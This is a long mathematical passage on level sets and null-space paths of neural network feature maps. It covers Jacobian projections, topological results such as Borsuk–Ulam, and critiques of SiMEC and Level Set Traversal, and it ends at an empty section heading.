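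Longer training may leave fewer boundaries to cross. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (Patel and Montúfar, 2024) defines a density of boundaries near the data, averaged over small random shifts of the units' thresholds. It counts a unit only if an active path connects it to the output. That restriction makes sense here too, because a unit with no effect on the features has a = 0 and causes no drift. In the paper's experiments, as in earlier ones by Humayun and colleagues, the density fell late in training. The paper also proves a link between low density and hidden layers whose Jacobians have low rank, so the same networks may have both more null directions and fewer crossings. These results apply near the data, however, and a long null-space path may not stay there.

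The bound goes to zero with ε only if K does not grow as the steps get shorter, but K can grow if the path crosses the same boundary repeatedly. An example is the feature x₁ + |x₂|, which a ReLU network can compute because |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). The path starts at (0, 1), where the feature is 1, and follows the target direction v = (1, 0) with ε = 0.003.

Above the line x₂ = 0, Pv is (½, −½), so the path slopes down to the right and reaches the line near (1, 0) with the feature still at 1. The level set has a corner there and turns back to the left, but Pv below the line is (½, ½), which points up and to the right. The path therefore zigzags across the line, moving 0.0015 to the right at each step, and the feature rises by the same amount on average, reaching 2 when x₁ does. With steps a tenth as long, the path takes ten times as many steps and the feature still rises to 2. For a smooth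 function, Pv would have shrunk to zero near such a point and the path would have stalled.

Benfenati and Marta's 2024 method avoids crossings. It counts the null directions after each step and halts if the number changes, since a change shows that the path has entered another linear piece. For leaky ReLU, a variant whose units keep a non-zero slope when "off", the number may stay the same, so the method also compares the slopes. This is a sensible safeguard, but Benfenati and Marta justify it by arguing that no connected set of inputs with equal outputs extends from one piece into another. That is true for a single ReLU layer when every unit's output counts as a feature, because a crossing turns some zero into a positive number, but it is false for later features. For example, the feature x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − 1) stays at 0 along a path that goes straight up from (0, 0) to (0, 1), on the boundary,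 and then diagonally to (−1, 2).

The bend at the boundary is necessary. If a direction v is null on both sides of a boundary, then awᵀv = 0. Unless the unit has no effect on the features, this means wᵀv = 0, so v runs parallel to the boundary and never crosses it. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that ResNet-50's average confidence in the source class was 0.96 on straight lines from the source photographs to the end points of their paths, compared with 0.99 at the source. This high confidence more likely comes from the softmax formula, which gives values near one whenever one logit is well ahead of the rest, even if the logits change considerably, than from the explanation they offer. They point out that if a line passes through K pieces, the gradients in those pieces typically share n − K null directions, which is a large number, but a line that follows one of these directions does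 not cross from piece to piece.

### How far a path can go

For images, the range of pixel values also limits how far a path can go, whatever the network. Pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, or between 0 and 1 after rescaling, in which case no two images are more than √n apart. Benfenati and Marta ran into a similar limit in their 2021 experiments, when they trained a network on a function whose level sets are parabolas. The null-space path left the square that contained the training data and soon departed from the true parabola. A path can stop at the edge of the allowed range or be projected back inside, but the projection is not a null step and may change the output.

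Within the permitted range, how far a path can go depends on the level set. Suppose a smooth curve of inputs with exactly equal features leads from x to y, and the Jacobian of a smooth f has rank m all along it. Null steps can then follow the curve as closely as we like, ending arbitrarily near y with an arbitrarily small change in the features. Conversely, if the length of the path stays fixed while ε shrinks, the end points can only approach inputs whose features equal those of x. The argument of Smith and colleagues thus proves that the features can change arbitrarily little over whatever distance the level set allows, but not that every input has a distant input with nearly equal features.

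For the function f(x) = x₁² + x₂², no other input has the same value as the origin, even though the Jacobian there is (0, 0) and every direction is null. A path of length C that starts at the origin and follows null directions in steps of length ε raises f by ε² at each step. It therefore ends at a distance of √(Cε) from the origin, which goes to zero with ε.

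## Inputs whose features are exactly equal

Smith and colleagues construct inputs with nearly equal features. When m is smaller than n, some inputs also have exactly equal features. The proof requires only a continuous feature map, not a Jacobian or a path, so it covers ReLU networks as well as smooth ones.

### No continuous map to fewer dimensions is one-to-one

A map is one-to-one if no two inputs have the same output. A map from two numbers to one can be one-to-one. For example, we can interleave the decimal digits of two numbers between 0 and 1, so that 0.123… and 0.456… become 0.142536…. We can read both numbers off the result, so no two pairs have the same output. But this map is not continuous. With the second number at 0.456, the result jumps from about 0.15 to about 0.24 as the first number reaches 0.2.

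*Metaphors in systolic geometry* (2010) recounts that Georg Cantor spent a long time trying to prove that no continuous map from fewer dimensions can cover a space with more. In 1890 Giuseppe Peano found continuous maps that do. But L. E. J. Brouwer proved that a continuous map from more dimensions to fewer is never one-to-one.

This follows from Brouwer's theorem on the invariance of domain. A set is open if every point in it has a small ball around it that lies in the set. According to the theorem, a continuous one-to-one map from an open set in n-dimensional space into the same space has an open image.

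*The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* (2020) derives the result for fewer dimensions by padding with zeros. Suppose f were continuous and one-to-one, with n input dimensions and m < n features. Appending n − m zeros to every list of features gives a map with n outputs that is still continuous and one-to-one, so its image should be open. But the last output is always zero, so the image can't contain a ball. This contradiction shows that a continuous f must send at least two inputs to the same features.

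The argument works inside any ball of inputs, so every neighbourhood of every image contains two inputs with exactly equal features. Smith and colleagues use a closely related fact in their formal proof that f must shrink some distances by more than any fixed factor.

Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the pair. *The Brouwer invariance theorems in reverse mathematics* makes this precise by proving that the theorem is equivalent, over a weak base theory, to weak König's lemma. That lemma is the statement that certain infinite trees contain an infinite path, and it gives no general way to compute one.

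The theorem also treats pixels and features as real numbers, but a computer stores each with finitely many bits, so we can count the possible images and feature values. At 8 bits per input number, ResNet-50 has 2 to the power 1,204,224 possible inputs. Its 2,048 features, at 32 bits each, can take at most 2 to the power 65,536 combinations of values, so a vast number of stored images must share their features exactly. Counting doesn't prove that any images share features in the digit network, because there are 2 to the power 6,272 possible images and up to 2 to the power 16,384 combinations of values for its 512 features.

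### Opposite points with equal features

The two inputs in Brouwer's theorem may be very close together. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, any continuous map from the surface of a sphere in n-dimensional space to n − 1 numbers has the same output at some pair of opposite points, which are a full diameter apart. For example, at any moment, two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and air pressure. If f has fewer than n − 1 features, we can again pad with zeros, so the theorem applies whenever m is smaller than n.

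For any input and any radius r, the sphere of radius r centred on that input contains two opposite points with exactly equal features. These points are 2r apart.

The proof is short for two inputs and one feature, where the sphere is a circle, but it requires more topology when there are more features. On the circle, the feature at a point minus the feature at the opposite point changes sign when the point moves halfway round, because the two points swap places. This difference varies continuously, so it must be zero somewhere in between, where the two opposite points have equal features.

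If pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, the largest sphere of images that fits in this range has radius ½. Its opposite points are only 1 apart, which is how far an image moves when one input number changes from 0 to 1.

We can do much better by deforming the sphere. With three pixels and one feature, the permitted images form a cube, and the point opposite an image is its negative, in which each value v becomes 1 − v. Six edges of the cube form a closed loop through the corners (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1). The negative of every image on the loop is also on the loop, halfway round. By the same argument as for the circle, some image on the loop has the same feature as its negative. At least two of its three pixels are fully black or fully white, and these change by 1 in the negative, so the two images are at least √2 apart.

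A standard construction in topology extends this to any number of pixels n and features m. It deforms a sphere with an m-dimensional surface to fit into the part of the pixel range where at least n − m values are 0 or 1, so that opposite points on the sphere become an image and its negative. Every continuous network with fewer features than inputs therefore gives exactly the same features to some image and its negative that are at least √(n − m) apart. For the features of ResNet-50, this bound is 385, and the maximum distance between permitted images is 388. For the logits of the digit network, the bound is 27.8 and the maximum is 28.

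So every such network, whatever its training, has pairs of extremely distant inputs with exactly equal features. But nearly all the pixel values in these pairs are at their minimum or maximum, and the argument gives no reason to think that either image resembles a photograph.

### Inputs without a twin

Neither theorem lets us choose one of the two inputs. For example, the function x₁² + x₂² equals 10 at both (3, 1) and (3, −1), which lie on the circle of radius 1 around (3, 0). But the origin can't be part of any such pair, because the function equals 0 only there.

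The same can happen in a neural network. Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that replaces z with ln(1 + eᶻ). A network with two inputs, four softplus units and one output can compute

f(x₁, x₂) = softplus(x₁) + softplus(−x₁) + softplus(x₂) + softplus(−x₂)

This is 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, at the origin and larger everywhere else, so no other input has exactly the same features as the origin in this network either. Inputs very close to the origin do share their features with other inputs, but only with those on small closed curves around the origin.

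### Level sets as surfaces

The level set of x consists of all inputs with the same features as x. If f is smooth and J(x) has rank m, the level set near x is a smooth surface of dimension n − m. An input can therefore lack nearby twins only if its Jacobian has rank below m.

Milnor proves this in *Topology from the Differentiable Viewpoint* (1965) by adding coordinates. The features alone can't identify an input near x, so he adds n − m numbers that distinguish steps in the null space. The features and the added numbers together have an invertible Jacobian at x, so they uniquely identify each input near x. Holding the features fixed and varying the added numbers traces out the level set near x.

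In the earlier example, the features are x₁ + x₂ and 2x₃. Together with x₁ − x₂, they determine x₁, x₂ and x₃. If x₁ − x₂ varies while the two features stay fixed, the input moves along a line in the direction (1, −1, 0), the null direction we found before.

In general, Milnor shows that the null space of J(x) is the set of directions tangent to the level set at x. A null step therefore moves along a tangent to a surface on which the features are constant. It changes the features slightly only because the surface curves away from the tangent.

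A list of features is a regular value of f if the Jacobian has rank m at every input that produces it. The whole level set of a regular value is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension n − m, by the regular value theorem. For the sum of n squares, every value except 0 is regular. The level sets of positive values are spheres of dimension n − 1, and the level set of 0 is a single point.

Level sets can take other shapes where the rank drops. The inputs for which x₁x₂ = 0 form two lines that cross at the origin, where the Jacobian is (0, 0). For the feature x₁², the Jacobian is zero along the line x₁ = 0. Every direction in the plane is null there, but only moving vertically keeps the feature at zero. A null space can therefore contain directions that are not tangent to any part of the level set.

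### How common are regular values?

A list of features is critical if the Jacobian has rank below m at some input that produces it. Sard's theorem shows that, for a sufficiently smooth f, the critical lists have measure zero, meaning that we can cover them with cubes of arbitrarily small total volume in feature space. Every feature list, even a critical one, therefore has regular values arbitrarily close to it.

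According to *Sard's theorem*, an entry in the online mathematical encyclopaedia nLab, "sufficiently smooth" means having more than n − m continuous derivatives. For the features of a network shaped like ResNet-50, that is at least 148,481. A network built from softplus qualifies because softplus has derivatives of every order. A ReLU network doesn't, but a simpler argument leads to much the same result. The network has finitely many linear pieces, and any piece whose Jacobian has rank below m maps its inputs into a flat set with fewer than m dimensions, which has no volume in feature space.

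However, a set of features with no volume can still contain the features of nearly every image. If the digit network's 512 features are the values after its last ReLU, a single unit that stays off near an image keeps the Jacobian from having full rank, so the image's feature list is critical. These lists all contain a zero, so together they have no volume in 512 dimensions, but every image in a dataset may have one. The Jacobian of ten softmax confidences never has full rank, so every possible output is critical.

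The level sets in these cases may still be smooth. If the Jacobian of a smooth f has the same rank k at all inputs near x, the level set near x is a smooth surface of dimension n − k. For example, suppose 300 of the digit network's 512 features are on at an image and have linearly independent gradients there, while the rest stay off at all nearby images. The level set near that image then has 484 dimensions instead of 272.

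### Measuring length by the change in features

Benfenati and Marta (2022), in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks I*, describe level sets through a new measure of length in the input space. The ordinary squared length of a step t is tᵀt. They replace it with

tᵀJᵀJt = ‖Jt‖²

which is the squared distance that the features move to first order. The matrix JᵀJ is called a pullback metric because it carries the ordinary measure of distance in feature space back to the inputs. It is "singular" because some non-zero steps have length zero, namely those in the null space.

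One of their examples has three inputs and two features, with the Jacobian

row 1: (1, 2, 2)
row 2: (3, 1, 5)

Here JᵀJ has the rows (10, 5, 17), (5, 5, 9) and (17, 9, 29). The dot product of each row with (8, 1, −5) is zero, so a step of (8, 1, −5) has length zero under the new measure, although its ordinary length is about 9.5. Since this map is linear, its null direction is the same everywhere, and each level set is a straight line in that direction.

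For a nonlinear network, JᵀJ changes from input to input, so we find the length of a curve by measuring each infinitesimal step with the JᵀJ at that point and adding up the results. The total equals the ordinary length of the curve that the features trace. A curve has length zero, and is called a null curve, exactly when the features are constant along it. A null curve is the limit of a null-space path as its steps become infinitely short.

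Two inputs belong to the same equivalence class if a null curve joins them. Under the assumptions of Benfenati and Marta, each class is a smooth connected surface whose tangent directions form the null space, and the classes fill the input space without overlapping. Their algorithm SiMEC explores one class by following null directions in small steps.

They originally define the classes slightly differently, through the distance between two inputs. This is the greatest number that does not exceed the length of any curve between them, and they place two inputs in one class if it is zero. They take it for granted that a distance of zero implies a null curve, but this can fail. Consider

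f(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁²)eˣ²

where the exponent is x₂. The feature is zero on two vertical lines, x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1, and no null curve joins them. But we can move down one line to x₂ = −10, cross over, and move up the other. During the crossing, the feature rises from zero to about 0.000045 and falls back, so the whole curve has a length of about 0.00009. Crossing further down makes it as short as we like. The distance is therefore zero, although no curve of length zero exists.

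The Jacobian of this function is never zero, so requiring full rank does not exclude the example. The example needs an unbounded input space, because the crossing must move further and further down. If pixel values stay in a closed range, every route between two separate parts of a level set changes the features by at least some fixed amount. Defining the classes by null curves avoids the problem altogether.

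### What the theory assumes

The 2022 paper assumes that each layer consists of a weight matrix, added constants and a smooth activation function with a smooth inverse. The spaces between layers must be open and connected, and every weight matrix must have full rank. Randomly drawn matrices have full rank with probability one.

Full-rank weight matrices don't guarantee that the whole network's Jacobian has full rank if some layer has more outputs than inputs. For example, both weight matrices of the four-unit softplus network have full rank, but its Jacobian at the origin is (0, 0). The class of the origin is a single point, although the theory predicts that every class is a curve. The digit network also has a layer with more outputs than inputs, so full-rank weights don't rule out points where its Jacobian lacks full rank.

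In their 2024 paper, Benfenati and Marta instead require each layer's Jacobian to have rank equal to the dimension of the next space. They also handle single-output functions for which this condition fails at some inputs, by removing every input with a zero gradient. They relax the smoothness condition to one continuous derivative and extend the theory to convolutional layers, residual blocks and recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sequence and keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Its classes change from one time step to the next, because two inputs that have the same effect with one memory may have different effects with another.

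Even a smooth network may not have the required rank. Benfenati and Marta include softmax among the admissible activations, but softmax has no inverse, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the confidences unchanged. They also give the equivalence classes of a classifier of ten digits 774 dimensions, which is correct if its outputs are independent logits. The Jacobian of softmax confidences has rank at most 9, so their equivalence classes have at least 775 dimensions.

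In *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2024) apply the theory to transformers on the grounds that transformer modules are smooth. They also assume full rank, but the Jacobian of layer normalisation sends two directions to zero. Layer normalisation therefore meets the condition only if we treat its output space as having two fewer dimensions.

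For ReLU networks, Benfenati and Marta apply the smooth theory separately inside each linear piece, so the classes can have different dimensions. For example, the feature ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) is zero on the quarter-plane where neither input is positive, so that class has two dimensions. Where the feature is positive, the classes have one dimension.

Benfenati and Marta end each class at the boundary of its linear piece, but the level set may continue past that boundary. To find which inputs have equal features, we have to follow the level set across boundaries.

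They also leave out max pooling, a layer that keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, because they consider it discontinuous, but it is continuous and piecewise linear, like ReLU. The theorems of Brouwer and Borsuk–Ulam still apply to ResNet-50, which contains such a layer.

### Separate parts of one level set

A level set may consist of several disconnected parts. Benfenati and Marta illustrate this with the Ackley function, a surface with many dips that researchers use to test optimisation methods. In their plot, one level set consists of four separate curves, each its own class. Equal features are therefore necessary but not sufficient for two inputs to belong to the same class.

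An exact null curve stays in the connected part of the level set where it starts. For the function (1 − x₁²)eˣ², a null curve from (1, 0) can only move along the line x₁ = 1, so it never reaches (−1, 0), although the feature is 0 at both points. Similarly, the image and its negative that the Borsuk–Ulam theorem provides have equal features, but there may be no null curve between them.

A network has only connected level sets if no layer has more outputs than inputs, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation is a leaky ReLU with positive slopes, which takes every real value exactly once. We can show this by working backwards from any list of features. Undoing an activation can bend a set but keeps it connected, and undoing a full-rank matrix extends the set along the matrix's null directions. The inputs with those features therefore form a single connected set. If m is smaller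 than n, this set extends to infinity, so every input has other inputs with exactly the same features at every distance, as long as pixel values are unbounded.

Ordinary image networks do not satisfy these conditions. In both the digit network and ResNet-50, the first layer outputs more numbers than it takes in. ResNet-50's takes in 150,528 and outputs 802,816. The level sets of these networks may have many separate parts, and the rank of the Jacobian at one input does not indicate how many.

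A search that compares features directly can move between parts. For example, the gradient procedure of Salman and colleagues changes one image until it has nearly the features of another, and it may end in a part that no null curve from the starting image reaches. So a null-space path that stalls, or keeps returning to the same region, does not rule out inputs farther away with the same features.

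If small changes in the features are acceptable, a path can follow near-null directions from one part of a level set to another. For the function (1 − x₁²)e^(x₂), the singular value in the horizontal direction on the line x₁ = 1 is 2 at x₂ = 0 but only about 0.00009 at x₂ = −10. The path can cross there to x₁ = −1 and climb to (−1, 0), and the feature never rises above 0.000046 on the way.

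## Computing a path along which the features stay nearly constant

To follow a level set, a computer takes a proposed direction, removes the part that would change the features, takes a small step along what remains, and repeats. The published procedures differ mainly in how much they remove. Smith and colleagues give one that removes every component the Jacobian maps to a change in the features, and another that removes a single direction and needs less computation. Benfenati and Marta's SiMEC finds null directions directly. Level Set Traversal, which produced the goose-to-terrier path, removes one direction and then corrects the error.

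### Removing everything the Jacobian responds to

Smith and colleagues describe the full projection in an appendix. At each step, it draws a random direction r of length one, computes the Jacobian J at the current input, and finds its SVD. It then subtracts the component of r along every vᵢ with a non-zero singular value:

u = r − ⟨v₁, r⟩v₁ − ⟨v₂, r⟩v₂ − …

The remainder u lies in the null space. The procedure moves the input by εu, then repeats with a new r and a new J.

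We can get the same u without an SVD. The part to remove is a combination of the rows of J, so it equals Jᵀc for some list c of m numbers. The remainder must satisfy J(r − Jᵀc) = 0, which means JJᵀc = Jr. If J has rank m, we can solve for c and obtain

u = (I − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹J)r

The matrix in front of r is the projection P onto the null space. In the earlier example with three inputs, J has the rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), so JJᵀ has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For r = (3, 1, 1), Jr is (4, 2), c is (2, ½), and Jᵀc is (2, 2, 1). Subtracting Jᵀc from r leaves (1, −1, 0), the null direction we found by hand.

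The formula fails when the rank of J is below m, because JJᵀ has no inverse. If the only cause is that some ReLU features are off, leaving out their rows is enough. In general, it is safer to use the SVD and subtract only the components along right singular vectors whose singular values exceed a tolerance.

### Returning to the level set

The projection removes only the first-order change in the features. Curvature can still move them by up to βε²/2 at each step. Smith and colleagues do not correct the accumulated error in either of their procedures. They treat it as a trade-off between the distance covered, the error tolerated and the number of steps.

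A standard remedy is to follow each null step with a small step back. Let y₀ be the features at the start of the path and e = f(x) − y₀ the current error. The shortest step d that cancels this error to first order is

d = −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹e

This step is perpendicular to the null space, so it does not undo the progress along the level set. Its length is at most ‖e‖/σₘ, where σₘ is the smallest singular value. By the earlier curvature bound, the error that remains is at most

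β‖e‖²/(2σₘ²)

On the circle, a null step of 0.1 from (1, 0) raises x₁² + x₂² from 1 to 1.01. One correction brings it down to 1.000025. Without corrections, 63 such steps, a path about as long as the circumference, raise it to 1.63. With a correction after each step, it stays within about 0.000025 of 1, because each correction removes nearly all the error before the next step adds more.

*Matrix-Free Least Squares Solvers* (2025) describes the same combination in constrained optimisation, where a single update moves along the level set of the constraint and back towards the required value at once. For a path that heads in a direction v, the update is

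x ← x + εPv − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(f(x) − y₀)

Both parts use the same J, so the correction adds little to the cost.

Small singular values make the correction unreliable. If σₘ is 0.001, an error of 0.01 in the features can require a step of length 10 in the input, far outside the region where the linear approximation holds. The usual fix is to add a small positive number μ to the diagonal of JJᵀ before inverting it. The correction then stays short, but it no longer removes errors along the directions with the smallest singular values.

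Repeating damped corrections of this kind from an arbitrary starting image can also find an input with prescribed outputs, without following a path. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) did this with two vision transformers that classify handwritten digits, starting from random images and applying up to 30 iterations of the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, a standard damped method. For fully connected networks, they instead worked backwards from the output, inverting one layer at a time and adding a random vector from the null space of each weight matrix.

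Both methods produced images that the network classified as the chosen digit with a probability of at least 0.9. Images from all but the simplest network looked like noise. Like other direct searches, these methods can end in a separate part of the level set. The layer-by-layer method returns an error when the inverse of an activation function grows without bound, and it replaces small singular values with zero to keep the calculation stable. Pattichis and colleagues therefore overstate when they write that this method generates all possible inputs for a given output.

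### How short the steps must be

The null space at one input is useful only where the Jacobian stays roughly the same. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured how far the Jacobian's linear prediction holds for seven image encoders, networks that turn an image into features. They moved 1,000 photographs along random directions and recorded the distance at which the change in features first differed from the prediction by more than 10 percent in size or direction.

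Distances are root mean square changes in pixel values, measured in grey levels, where one grey level is 1 on the 0-to-255 scale. The median distance at which the prediction failed was between 0.05 and 0.31 grey levels, depending on the encoder. For ResNet-50 and the two other encoders trained on labelled images, it was 0.12 to 0.16, which is a Euclidean length of about 0.2 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Along the most sensitive singular direction, the prediction failed at much shorter distances. In four encoders, it failed at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest distance tested.

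These distances show that the Jacobian of a photograph describes only a tiny neighbourhood, so a path between two photographs, which typically differ by tens of grey levels, needs many Jacobians or frequent corrections. The distances do not directly give a maximum length for null steps, because a 10 percent error in a small change may be negligible, and percentage error is undefined for a null direction, where the predicted change is zero.

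Saving the result can also move it off the level set. Rounding pixel values to whole numbers changes an image by about 0.29 grey levels, which exceeds the median distance for every encoder except DINOv2. The rounding error need not lie in the null space, so the features need checking again on the rounded image.

### What the Jacobian costs

For the features of ResNet-50, J takes up about 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Standard software computes J one row at a time, with one backward pass per feature, so each step of the path requires 2,048 backward passes.

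The linear algebra that follows takes little memory or computation if we use the m-by-m matrix JJᵀ. It occupies about 17 megabytes, and forming it takes on the order of m²n multiplications, or about 6 × 10¹¹. The n-by-n matrix JᵀJ gives the same singular values but occupies about 91 gigabytes, and finding its eigenvectors takes on the order of n³ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁵, which is larger by a factor of (n/m)², roughly 5,400.

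Computing a single full Jacobian is practical, as Salman and colleagues' work on ImageBind shows. Smith and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they call the full projection "prohibitively expensive" for large feature spaces, as do Chung and Kim when they call the full Jacobian intractable at image resolution, though both descriptions are fair for long paths from thousands of photographs. The Jacobian of the Wide ResNet that Smith and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 takes only 8 megabytes, so they could have run the full projection on at least a few images.

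We can also avoid storing J. Automatic differentiation can compute Jv or Jᵀw with about as much computation as one pass through the network, and the conjugate gradient method solves JJᵀc = Jr using only these products. The method converges quickly when the singular values of J are similar in size, but in trained networks they differ by large factors, which makes convergence slow.

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses such products to move through the space of a network's weights, where J would be far larger still. To steer towards a goal, it multiplies the desired direction by

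(I + JᵀJ/μ)⁻¹

This matrix divides the component along vᵢ by 1 + σᵢ²/μ. Components along null directions stay unchanged, while those with σᵢ² far above μ shrink almost to zero. The same filter would work for inputs. Because the shrinkage increases smoothly with σᵢ, no cutoff is needed to decide which singular values count as zero.

Chung and Kim estimate only the leading singular values, by applying J to a limited number of random directions. When computing a path, one could remove only the k most sensitive directions from each step. Each step would then change the features by up to σₖ₊₁ε to first order, which may be acceptable if the singular values fall off fast enough.

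### Removing only one gradient

Smith and colleagues' main procedure needs one backward pass per step. It keeps the distance ‖f(x) − y₀‖ constant instead of the features themselves. At each step it computes the gradient g of this distance, draws a random direction v, and removes the component of v along g:

u = v − (⟨v, g⟩/⟨g, g⟩)g

The procedure then moves the input by εu. The distance is zero at the start and has no usable gradient there, so the procedure begins with a small random change to the image.

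By the chain rule, g = Jᵀe/‖e‖, where e is again f(x) − y₀. Like the loss gradient in an attack, g is perpendicular to every null direction. The procedure permits every direction perpendicular to g, and these directions form an (n − 1)-dimensional space that contains the whole null space. This condition is therefore less restrictive than staying in the null space, although Smith and colleagues describe it as "more restrictive than it needs to be".

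In the example with three inputs, suppose the current error e is (0.1, 0), so only the first feature is off. Then g points along (1, 1, 0), and the procedure permits a step along (0, 0, 1), even though this changes the second feature at the fastest possible rate. A step of 0.1 in that direction changes the error to (0.1, 0.2) and increases its length from 0.1 to 0.22. To first order, the feature change εJu is perpendicular to e and leaves its length the same. But by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared length grows by ‖εJu‖² at every step, so the features drift outwards just as the input drifts off the circle.

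Ignoring curvature, the expected squared drift from a step of plain random noise is proportional to the sum of the squared singular values of J. Removing the component along g lowers this sum by ‖Jĝ‖² ≤ σ₁², where ĝ is g scaled to length one. If all 640 singular values of a network were equal, this would reduce the squared drift by 1/640. The procedure does much better than noise only if a single direction accounts for most of the sum.

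In the encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues measured, according to the Jacobian, the most sensitive direction moved the features about 130 to 220 times as far as a random one. Each input had 150,528 values, so σ₁² made up roughly 11 to 32 percent of the sum of the squared singular values. Removing it would reduce the feature drift by only about 6 to 18 percent. The CIFAR-10 networks may differ, but there is little reason to expect a large gain.

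### The CIFAR-10 walks

Smith and colleagues ran this procedure on Wide ResNets with different degrees of spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch distances. In networks without the low-pass filters they added in another experiment, the inputs moved by 4.47, while the features moved by 0.89 with the tightest limit (0.9), 0.71 with a limit of 6, and 0.67 without normalisation. When the random directions contained only low spatial frequencies, meaning gradual changes across the image, the features moved by 0.63, 0.50 and 0.48 respectively.

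The paper gives neither the step length nor the number of steps, and its appendix on architecture and training does not cover the search. The distance of 4.47 suggests some possible values because it is the square root of 20. A random path of N steps of length ε typically covers a distance of ε√N, so 2,000 steps of 0.1 would fit, as would 500 steps of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 4.47 corresponds to about 21 grey levels. This much noise is visible, but it does not turn one photograph into another.

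Testing whether the projection helped would require adding random noise of length 4.47 to the same images, without any projection, and measuring how far the features move. At least 79 percent of this network's input directions are null, so noise alone may change the features little. If the noise moved them several times farther than 0.9, the projection would explain why they moved so little in the experiment. But if it also moved them by about 0.9, the experiment would show only that the network is insensitive to noise, which is less than Smith and colleagues set out to find. The calculation above suggests that the distance would be closer to 0.9.

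It would also help to compare the 0.89 with another distance, such as the typical feature distance between two images of the same class. Features have no natural unit, so the number can be called small only relative to such a reference.

### SiMEC and its step length

SiMEC obtains its directions from JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero are null directions. In the version for transformers, Benfenati and colleagues compute JᵀJ at the current input, find all its eigenvectors, randomly choose one with eigenvalue zero, and take a step along it. After the last step, they move the result to the nearest permitted input.

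They set the step length to 1/σ₁, using a theorem about differential equations in which a Lipschitz constant limits how far one can safely follow a solution. That constant measures how fast the direction of travel changes from place to place, whereas σ₁ measures how fast the features change. So σ₁ does not bound the curvature, which causes the error in a null step.

On the function x₁² + x₂², the rule gives a first step of 0.5 from (1, 0), which raises the function's value from 1 to 1.25. After 1,000 steps the value is about 22. The rule also gives extremely long steps when σ₁ is close to zero, as it can be for the softmax outputs of a very confident classifier. Benfenati and colleagues advise small steps for SiMEC, and a correction after each step would make the step length matter less.

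In earlier work on small networks, Benfenati and Marta monitor the path through its energy, the sum of the squared first-order feature changes along it. If this energy is evaluated only at the start of each step, it is zero up to rounding for any null step, however much the features have drifted from f(x₀). Comparing f(x) with f(x₀) measures this drift more directly and takes one forward pass.

The computation SiMEC needs grows as n³ because it finds every eigenvector of an n-by-n matrix, though it uses only one. Benfenati and colleagues report an average of about 339 seconds for 1,000 steps on a small four-layer transformer trained on handwritten digits, using an NVIDIA A100 data-centre processor. Since that network has ten outputs, ten backward passes and the inverse of a 10-by-10 matrix, or a 9-by-9 one for softmax outputs, would be enough to project a random vector onto the null space.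 The result is as good a null direction as any single eigenvector, and the computation grows only in proportion to n.

Benfenati and colleagues compared SiMEC with a trial-and-error method that adds random changes and reverses direction when the predicted digit changes. The trial-and-error method produced up to 36,000 images in the same time, but most were a single shade of grey. After images with very little contrast were excluded, an average of 19 remained, while all 1,000 from SiMEC passed. This test checked only contrast, not whether SiMEC kept the outputs constant or whether its images look like digits.

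Other results from Benfenati and colleagues suggest that the outputs did not always stay constant. They ran SiMEC on the network's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent patches of the image. They then limited the embeddings to the range of the training data and decoded them into pixels. In one example, the network still classified an image of an 8 as an 8 after 1,000 steps. But in runs from 14 images of the digit 4, some of the decoded images changed class. Limiting and decoding the embeddings may have contributed to this, and so may the step length.

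### Heading for a target image

Balasubramanian and colleagues give their path a destination. Level Set Traversal starts from a source photograph x_s and has a target photograph x_t from another class. At each iteration it does the following:

1. It computes the difference x_t − x between the target and the current image.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss for the source class. The loss depends only on the confidence in that class, so its gradient is parallel to that of the confidence.
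3. It removes the component of the difference along this gradient and moves by 1 percent of the rest.
4. It adds a small step that raises the confidence again, changing no pixel value by more than 0.002.
5. It stops if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source photograph.

The method also averages the correction over recent iterations to smooth it. With these settings, running 400 iterations on a batch of 100 photographs took about 102 seconds on one graphics card.

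In tests on 500 photographs with a normally trained ResNet-50, the root-mean-square difference between end image and target was 0.008 with the correction and 0.093 without it, presumably because many uncorrected paths hit the limit on lost confidence and stopped early. A correction ten times smaller than the default worked just as well. The early steps clearly need some correction because they are large. Two photographs in these tests differed by about 0.39 at the start, so the first step covers about one grey level, which is several times the distance over which Szymkowiak and colleagues found ResNet-50 to be nearly linear.

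The projection removes almost nothing from each step. If every iteration closed exactly 1 percent of the remaining difference, the distance would fall from 0.141 after 100 iterations to 0.052 after 200, 0.019 after 300 and 0.007 after 400. The measured distances are 0.052, 0.019 and 0.008, so the path from the goose to the terrier is nearly a straight line. With steps of 4 percent, 100 iterations reached the same distance of 0.008, so the default settings take about four times as long as necessary.

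An end image that differs from a photograph of a terrier by two brightness levels, but that the network confidently classifies as a goose, is also an adversarial example of the terrier. Targeted attacks have long produced such images, but the connection to the source photograph is new. Balasubramanian and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of photographs, attacked one photograph in each pair until the network assigned it the class of the other, and followed the straight line between the attacked image and the other photograph. The median confidence fell almost to zero along these lines, but not along the lines from source photographs to the end images of Level Set Traversal.

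The confidence drops quickly if such a line is extended even slightly past its end image. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region of high confidence as a star, with the source photograph at its centre and narrow arms extending towards the photographs of every other class. Such arms are common in their tests, and they call it plausible, as an extrapolation, that there is one for every photograph.

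### Normal and adversarially trained networks

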